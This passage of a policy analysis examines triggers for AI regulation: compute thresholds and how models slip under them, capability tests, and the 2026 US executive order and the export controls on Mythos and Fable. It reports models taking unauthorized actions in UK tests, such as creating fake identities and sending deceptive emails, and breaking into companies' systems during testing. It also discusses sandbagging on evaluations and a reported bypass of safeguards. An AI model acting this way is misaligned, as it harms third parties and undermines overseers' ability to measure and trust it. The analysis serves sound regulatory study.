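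The EU has no separate compute threshold for biological models. Its 10^25 FLOP threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only predicts weather or simulates physical systems, which it does not count as general-purpose. By the same reasoning, a model that can only design proteins would not count either, however much compute was used to train it.

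### Compute thresholds in late 2026

One round of amendments left the EU figure unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, still has 10^25. The Commission's page for the guidelines lists only the version of July 18, 2025. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note included a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

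South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and a decree set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The table compares it with the main thresholds elsewhere.

| Law or proposal | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Status | Duty it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23, if the model can generate language, or images or video from text | In force; indicative only | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
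| EU, models with systemic risk | 10^25 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| EU, modified models | One-third of the original's compute | In force; indicative only | Take on a provider's duties for the modified model |
| EU, proposed increase reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | 10^26, with regular reviews | Proposed | The duties for systemic risk, for fewer models |
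| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | In force | Identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life; monitor and respond to safety incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report safety incidents |

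None of these thresholds triggers a full duty to show that a system is safe. The EU's duties for systemic risk come closest. They require the developer to assess and reduce its model's risks, but not to get approval before release.

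## Why compute thresholds go out of date and how models slip under them

A fixed compute threshold can go out of date in two opposite ways. Companies use more training compute each year, so the threshold covers more and more models, including ordinary ones. Meanwhile, developers find better training methods, so an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP to train takes much less, and dangerous models can appear below the threshold. Raising the threshold eases the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

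### More models above the threshold

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26, using the research group Epoch AI's database. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 above 10^25. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was probably the first above 10^26, at an estimated 4 to 5 × 10^26.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (90% intervals). They also expected each year to add more models than the year before. The number of companies with duties should grow more slowly than the number of models, since a large developer may release several such models a year.

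As more models cross the threshold, the regulator's workload grows, but that doesn't by itself mean the threshold covers too much. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would then match one that would have taken about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP (10^25 × 3^5) in 2023. It may be ordinary among its competitors and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. The threshold covers too much only if the danger comes mainly from a model being ahead of all others, or if society's defenses have improved enough to make the older abilities harmless.

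### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a tenfold fall takes

*t* = ln 10 / ln *r* years.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives published estimates of *r* ranging from 3 to 60. An ability that now takes 10^25 FLOP would take 10^24 in about two years if *r* is 3, and in just under seven months if *r* is 60.

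*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of the low estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the prices of running models on benchmarks. They used only open models, so that competition between sellers would not distort the trend, and after dividing out the falling price of hardware they found a fall of about threefold a year. However, that figure is for the cost of running a model, while compute thresholds are based on the compute used to train one.

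The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level on a general capability index, it fits a line through only the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. On a weighted average of these lines, the compute needed to reach a given level falls about 58-fold a year, within a plausible range of 16 to 60. This estimate could be too high because developers may have trained newer models with the benchmarks in mind, or the questions may have leaked into the training data. Newer models have also had more training in reasoning, which raises their scores in ways that pre-training compute doesn't reflect.

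Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems but are small. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these make a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But the largest runs used a millionth of the EU threshold, and Patel and Han warn that better data may matter less for large models. They also think the main value of better model designs was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment at this scale cannot show.

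| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training experiments | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| Epoch AI | Training compute for a set performance | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of running open models | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| Amodei | Informed guess | 4-fold | 1.7 years |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Record holders for efficiency | 16- to 60-fold | 10 to 7 months |

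These methods partly answer different questions. To learn how quickly a threshold stops catching a dangerous ability, a regulator needs to know about the most efficient developer, because developers differ greatly in efficiency and one dangerous model below the threshold is enough for it to fail. The record-holder method therefore measures the right thing, even if benchmark problems make its result too high. Epoch AI's more recent review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, concludes that the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. At tenfold a year, a threshold that was right when legislators passed it would be ten times too high a year later.

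By 2024, two Chinese models performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o with less than 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, so by the 6*PD* formula it took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o, and DeepSeek V3 matched it, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than ten times as much as DeepSeek V3. The European Commission's broader count could bring the Qwen model close to 10^25 if Alibaba also used a lot of compute on private synthetic data and reinforcement learning. To reach that level, DeepSeek V3 would need to have used twice as much compute on those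 as on pre-training. Similar scores on general benchmarks don't prove that two models are equally dangerous, but the link between compute and capability rests on the same kind of evidence.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly each predicted unseen text after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. METR would have expected the decline to slow, because under standard scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute reduces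 loss by less than the one before.

The data don't show that algorithmic progress became seven times faster, because loss can fall when a developer uses more compute or when it uses compute better. If OpenAI mainly used more compute, its new models are further above the threshold than the old ones, and the law easily covers them. If it mainly found better methods, other developers may soon reach the same loss with much less compute, and some of their models will fall below the threshold. To tell which happened, we would need each model's training compute as well as its loss.

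A less dramatic explanation comes from a LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. If so, the steep part of the curve partly reflects OpenAI catching up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this but calls it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen text is small.

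GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pre-training loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pre-training, through reasoning models in particular. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss but had capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A threshold that counts only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler prefer, would probably have treated those two models alike. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index rose by 14 points a year once reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

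METR's analysis shows that the pace can change several-fold within months at a single company, and that an official who projected the 2022 to 2025 trend forward would have been badly wrong about 2026. That is a good reason to review thresholds often, though a legislator cannot determine from the analysis what the threshold should be.

### Building on models that already exist

A developer can save compute without any advance in methods by starting from an existing model. Most estimates of algorithmic progress leave out this saving because they compare models as if each had been trained from scratch.

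In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by training on the teacher's answers. In a related method, kickstarting, the teacher guides only the early part of training. The new model then learns by itself and may overtake the teacher. In reincarnation, a developer carries over what an earlier model learned instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods can save up to about 90% of training compute. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch, which is above the EU threshold, might then take 5 × 10^24, which is below it.

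The European Commission's count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. It includes the compute used to generate private training data, but generating data takes little compute. A teacher with 400 billion parameters would use about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to write 100 billion tokens of training data, which would add less than 2% to the student's total.

If the teacher is itself above the threshold, officials know about it and can require its developer to guard against copying. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a harder case, in which the teacher is also below the threshold and neither model triggers a duty. They suggest that regulators allow for a saving of up to ten times when they calculate the compute of a reused model, so that a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 2 × 10^25. This would close much of the gap, but ten is the top of the estimated range, and applying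 it to every student would cover many that gained much less from their teachers. Officials would also have to know that a teacher existed, and a developer who had secretly trained on a competitor's answers would have good reason not to disclose it.

In model expansion, a developer adds layers to a trained model or widens the existing ones, then continues training, so the larger model keeps what the smaller one learned. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by between 20% and 76%. For a model that would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch, a 20% reduction leaves 1.6 × 10^25, still above the EU threshold, but a 76% reduction leaves 4.8 × 10^24, which is below it. They acknowledge that all these estimates are rough, because the experiments behind them were not designed to measure reductions in compute.

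### Using more compute when the model runs

A developer can also train a weaker model and make up the difference with extra compute each time someone uses it. The model might reason for much longer, for example, or try a problem 1,000 times and keep the best answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can replace about 99% of training compute. In mathematics and coding, where it is easier to check which answers are right, 100,000 to a million times the usual compute can replace 99.9% or more. In Ansari's example, an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training needs only 10^24 plus heavy inference compute, which would put the model far below both the EU and the American thresholds.

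Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many answers someone wants. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 400 billion parameters uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Suppose an answer usually takes that much compute. If each answer took 1,000 times as much, the extra compute would cancel out the saving in training after roughly 120 million answers. At 100 times as much, it would take about 1.2 billion answers. A company with a popular chatbot could pass either number quickly and would do better to train the larger model. Someone who wanted 10,000 answers about a pathogen would need less than 1% of the compute the developer had used for training.

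Inference is therefore a poor way for a large company to avoid regulation, but a small group could use it effectively to get dangerous help from an unregulated model. Inference has limits, since a model that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail however many times it tries. Barnett adds that if dangerous results require a great deal of inference compute, only large computing clusters may be able to produce them, and governments can monitor those more easily.

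### A threshold that rises with the largest training run

One way to stop the number of covered models from growing is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. For example, a law could cover any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Once someone completed a run of 2 × 10^27, it would rise to 2 × 10^26. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule like this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

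Officials would need a reliable figure for the compute used in the largest run. Many leading developers don't publish their training compute, so an agency would have to collect the figures in confidence and announce the resulting threshold. Developers would lose some certainty, because a competitor's larger run could exempt a model from the duty, though it could never make an exempt model subject to it. A company might benefit from completing one enormous, wasteful run if this exempted the rest of its models.

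The more serious fault is that the threshold rises while the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls. Suppose that each year the largest training run uses four times as much compute and methods become three times as efficient. The most capable exempt model would then improve each year as much as if its compute had grown 12-fold with no change in methods. In the example above, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need evidence of safety one year and not the next, although the model had not changed. A rising threshold may be acceptable if the main concern is the unknown abilities of the newest models, and it keeps an agency's workload manageable. It is poorly suited to preventing help with biological weapons, because that help is just as dangerous from the twentieth-best model as from the best.

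### Adjusting compute for efficiency

Effective compute is an attempt to correct for better methods directly. In its simplest form,

*E* = *C* × *A*

where *C* is the training compute a developer actually used and *A* is how many times more efficient its methods are than those of a reference year. A threshold in effective compute falls automatically, in terms of actual compute, as methods improve.

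*A* is hard to measure. With 2023 as the reference year and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, *A* is 27 by 2026 if methods have become three times as efficient each year, and the law covers models that used more than about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. If methods have become 60 times as efficient each year, *A* is 216,000 and the threshold is about 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, low enough to cover many small projects. These rates are the two ends of the published range, and after three years they give thresholds 8,000 times apart.

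A single industry-wide value of *A* would also be wrong for most developers, because some are much more efficient than others. Even one developer's models may need different values, because some techniques help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A developer that tested it only on small models would report too low a figure for its large ones.

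The clause that California legislators dropped from SB 1047, which covered models likely to match a 2024 model above the threshold, was a verbal version of effective compute. It measured performance by common benchmarks, which avoids having to calculate *A*. But a law that relies on benchmark scores is using a general capability test, and it loses much of the advantage of knowing before training whether a model is covered.

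A threshold could also use pretraining loss, which reflects both compute and efficiency. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post by OpenAI's chief scientist that released the company's data, proposes perplexity, another way of expressing loss, as a shared measure for safety standards. It suggests that developers agree on limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a stated milestone. This resembles an affirmative safety burden with loss as part of the trigger. Developers could also forecast loss before training more accurately than they could forecast a particular dangerous ability.

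Comparing companies would require a common set of test data that no developer had trained on, and a method of adjusting for differences in how models divide text into tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a competent third party could supply the shared data fairly easily. They worry more about manipulation. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity on ordinary English. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. They still support the proposal as something developers could amend and extend.

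Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, and stressed that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. Lorica reports that Anthropic expects a limit on loss to push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. This objection is strong because GPT-4o and o3 would have been on the same side of almost any such limit. Loss is worse than a full count of training compute for catching models that are dangerous because of what they learned after pre-training.

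### Counting inference

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators take inference compute into account, but a law would first have to specify which quantity matters. The total that a model uses over its lifetime mostly measures its popularity, so any threshold on it would eventually catch a harmless translation service with enough users and miss a dangerous model with very few. The compute that a system may use on a single task is more relevant, because it can make up for weaker training. A regulator could treat a model trained with 10^24 FLOP as equivalent to a larger one if its developer offers it with 1,000 times the usual compute per answer.

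Such a rule would work best for a company that runs the model on its own servers, where it controls and records how much compute each customer uses. Even then, the company would have to test how much its model gains from extra compute, since that gain varies so much between mathematics and other subjects. Customers could also divide one large task into many small requests, perhaps across several accounts. To detect this, the company would have to look closely at what people ask, and Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs.

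Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing inference and found that some commercial technology already supports 15 of them. But that finding assumes a cooperative company and users of limited skill, and none of the 20 was adequate against a determined state running its own models. Open weights are a problem even without such an adversary. Barnett writes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot know how much inference compute other people will use, so cannot report it.

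## Measured dangerous capabilities as a trigger

Regulators care about training compute mainly because it suggests what a model can do. A capability trigger depends on tests of the model itself. If the tests work, the law covers dangerous models, even those that were trained with little compute or learned their dangerous skills after pre-training, and exempts large but harmless ones.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

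A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model becomes too dangerous to build or release without further safety measures. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of a risk threshold in which AI must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. A capability threshold for the same danger might be the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help.

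The same ability can carry different risks. A model that a company offers only to a few hospitals is less risky than an equally capable one with open weights. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle decisions. US aviation rules limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate such figures from long records of how aircraft parts fail, but there is no comparable record for AI.

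Their solution is to choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and use those abilities as the threshold in practice. Suppose 200 people a year try to make a certain pathogen, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The expected number of successes is 0.002 a year. If a regulator will accept 0.01 a year, a model can raise each person's chance to at most 1 in 20,000, a fivefold increase, and the capability threshold is the test result that indicates that much help. If 400 people try, the limit for the same model falls to a 2.5-fold increase.

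An affirmative safety burden can use both a capability threshold and a risk threshold. A developer whose model crosses the capability threshold must provide evidence that the model's risk is below the risk threshold.

### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies adopted capability thresholds before governments did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two, High and Critical, for biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement abilities. OpenAI promises not to deploy models that reach High "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". For models that reach Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release them.

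Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, paired levels of ability with required protections that it called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organized around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with outside review, and its notes on AI Safety Levels are in an appendix. Anthropic seems to be relying less on fixed levels of ability and more on arguments about risk.

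OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" is as vague as the "acceptable levels" in Anthropic's earlier promise about AI research. A company can use vague words in a policy that it interprets itself, but a law needs more precise ones. OpenAI's separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses the compute thresholds in laws such as the EU's. An OpenAI model could therefore be above a legal threshold and below both of the company's own, or the reverse.

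Cyber abilities are the easiest of the three to test directly, because a tester can give a model a copy of real software and see whether it breaks in. Testers can't responsibly let volunteers make a biological weapon, so they rely on substitutes such as exam questions or harmless laboratory procedures. They can give a model sample AI research projects, but the main concern is how much it would speed up a whole company's research, which might take months to observe.

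### From a test result to a legal duty

To turn a test into a trigger, officials have to choose a harm and a measurable task that represents it, set a score, and decide who runs the test and when. The UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests in July 2026 that show how much these choices matter. The institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

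If a law meant to prevent cyberattacks that work by deceiving people covered any model that took 10 or more such actions in a test, it would cover Mythos 5 but not GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the institute said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors rather than 19 separate incidents. If officials counted behaviors instead, Mythos 5 might fall below 10 too. The comparison is also fair only if both models had the same tools, time and number of attempts.

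Counting unauthorized actions measures what a model tends to do more than what it can do, so a model that could deceive people just as well but kept to its assigned task would score zero. To find out whether criminals could misuse that model, a tester would have to instruct it to deceive someone in a controlled setting.

Anthropic's customers were already using Mythos 5 in early June, so the July results would have come too late to trigger a rule about release. But earlier testing can itself do harm. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during safety testing. In Meta's case, a contractor's mistake had given the model internet access. A law therefore has to require the developer to contain the model before any test shows that it is dangerous.

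### The circularity objection

If only dangerous models have to be tested, someone must first test models to find out which ones are dangerous. This problem can be addressed by first filtering models with a measure that is easy to apply, and Heim and Koessler suggest training compute. Koessler and colleagues also recommend filtering first, then using capability as a key trigger for further safety measures.

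Suppose again that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a full test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A compute filter selects 20 models for testing, including 4 of the dangerous ones. To try to catch the dangerous model the filter missed, officials could also run a quick automated test on the other 80 and give the full test to any it flags. Assume the quick test has a 50% chance of flagging the dangerous model and flags 5% of the harmless ones.

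| Method | Full tests | Dangerous models caught, on average | Harmless models flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every model | 100 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Compute filter, then full test | 20 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Compute filter, with a quick test for the rest | About 24 | About 4.1 | About 2 |

If a quick test costs a fiftieth as much as a full one, the last method costs about as much as 26 full tests. It catches most of what universal testing would catch for about a quarter of the cost. The reply to the circularity objection therefore works as long as the quick test is cheap enough to apply widely.

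### Errors in measurement

A model's score on a capability test depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, a test with one attempt will usually find nothing. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 92%. A criminal with enough money can make 50 attempts, so a legal threshold has to specify the number of attempts and the tools available. It also has to specify whether safeguards are on during the test, because they limit what an ordinary customer can do but not what someone can do after stealing the weights or finding a way around the safeguards.

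Chance can also strongly affect the results of small trials. If 12 of 40 novices complete a harmless laboratory procedure with a model's help, and 6 of another 40 complete it with only a search engine, the model seems to have doubled the success rate, from 15% to 30%. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +33 percentage points, so the model may have given no help or much more than it seemed to. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 520 people in each group.

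The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. A low score could mean that it lacks an ability or that it is performing below its ability, and a developer could deliberately train it to do badly. Testers can check by fine-tuning the model to do as well as possible on the task, but this requires much more access than customers have. In the company frameworks, the developer usually chooses the tests and interprets the results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards, is made up of the company's own leaders. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage companies to produce artificially low risk estimates, and capability thresholds create much the same incentive.

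When testers find no dangerous capability, the model may still have one. If a model fails at a task 100 times out of 100, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Someone who tried 1,000 times might then succeed about 30 times.

One response is to cover a model when nobody can show that it is below the threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber abilities, then announced that new test results and expert assessments meant it could no longer "rule out" Critical abilities. This approach suits an affirmative burden, since uncertainty counts against the developer. But it could cover too many models. Once ordinary models pass all the available tests, developers cannot use those tests to show that a model is below the threshold, so the threshold stops separating dangerous models from the rest until someone writes harder tests.

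### The executive order of June 2, 2026

In 2026 the United States began to use a capability trigger based on cyber abilities. In April, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, which could find complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In early May the government announced deals to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had already updated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

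*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order contains no compute figure, score or list of tasks.

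Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model it is building qualifies. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. Under the order, the 30 days come before this release to partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before the later public release. A previous draft allowed up to 90 days.

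The order deals with circularity by letting developers decide which models to bring forward. This takes very little effort, but it misses any dangerous model whose developer doesn't volunteer it. The trigger also covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The EU's test of "high-impact capabilities" is not limited to cyberattacks.

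### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On June 12, seven weeks before the new benchmark was due, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

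No published test result triggered the export controls. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, summarizes public reports that a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

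Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already publicly known flaws, which other available models could also find without any trick. Anthropic also said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop almost all new releases.

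This argument depends on whether a threshold measures what a model can do or what it adds to the models people already have. If it measures what a model can do, Anthropic can't defend its model by pointing to equally capable ones, and the government should have restricted those too. If it measures what a model adds, Anthropic's point is strong, but one dangerous release could then exempt every later model that is no more dangerous. The government could also argue that a small gap in the safeguards matters more when the model is more capable. That depends on how much of Mythos' cyber ability the technique could unlock, which testers could measure. But in June the government had not even published the letter, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

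The legal basis was also new. Lutnick relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown points out that the department had not previously treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also concluded, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to cloud software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority.

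On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5. On June 30 he lifted all the controls in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Also on June 26, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested without requiring a license. OpenAI told officials which partners had early access, and released the model widely on July 9. OpenAI's framework allows the release of a model rated High once the company considers the safeguards sufficient, so the government was asking for more caution than the framework required. The government didn't announce what test result, if any, had prompted the request.

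### What the government has not published

Officials finished the framework at the start of August and showed it to a group of companies at the White House. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had no plans to publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

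On October 30 the government replied that all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's index of them. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. 28 others are messages to AI companies about which partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest message is from June 25, which suggests that officials were treating at least one model as covered five weeks before they finished the framework.

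| Part of the trigger | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Misuse of advanced cyber abilities | Whether the framework adds other harms |
| Task | Officials must develop a benchmark | The tasks in the benchmark |
| Score | The NSA director makes the determination | The threshold |
| Tester and timing | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to partners | The framework's detailed terms |
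| Result | The government reviewed some named models | Which models officials have designated, and why |

Nolan reports that the framework is said to cover closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the White House briefing said neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, including those from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. That is a serious gap for a trigger based on danger, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

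It makes sense to keep the benchmark's tasks secret, because developers could train their models on published tasks and some tasks might help attackers. But officials could still publish which kinds of ability they test and roughly what level counts. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, but reviews would be slower and more expensive.

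### Whether the review is voluntary

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because after the controls on Anthropic, other developers could no longer treat a government request as optional. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that no statute or public standard limits this power, so a president could secretly delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to burdensome regulation, has also called the arrangement "de facto licensing".

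The administration's case begins with the order's statement that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance requirement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI. Early access for trusted partners serves that purpose by letting hospitals, banks and utilities repair flaws before attackers get the same tools. In defense of the secrecy, the administration argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partner lists come from companies' confidential customer lists.

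The administration is right that, under the order's text, a developer can decline a review without breaking the law. But declining now looks risky, as the Center for American Progress says, because the Commerce Department has shown that it can use a different law to take a model off the market. The June controls are weak evidence, though, that the government punishes companies for refusing to cooperate. Anthropic said it had spent weeks before Fable's launch testing the safeguards with the US government and others, and the government restricted the model anyway.

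## Deployment domain and reach as triggers

A deployment-domain trigger is based on the assumption that most of the risk lies in how people use a model. When a language model drafts an email badly, the sender can usually fix it. If the same model screens job applicants, its mistakes can deny people jobs, and if it helps control a power grid, they can leave a city without electricity. A capability test would give the same result in all three cases. A domain trigger requires the hiring and power-grid systems to be shown safe, but not the email assistant.

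### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its provider intends it for a listed sensitive use. The provider, usually the developer, must assess and reduce the system's risks and show that it works accurately before selling it. This affirmative burden is mild because the law sets no maximum probability of harm and lets providers check their own compliance for most of the listed uses.

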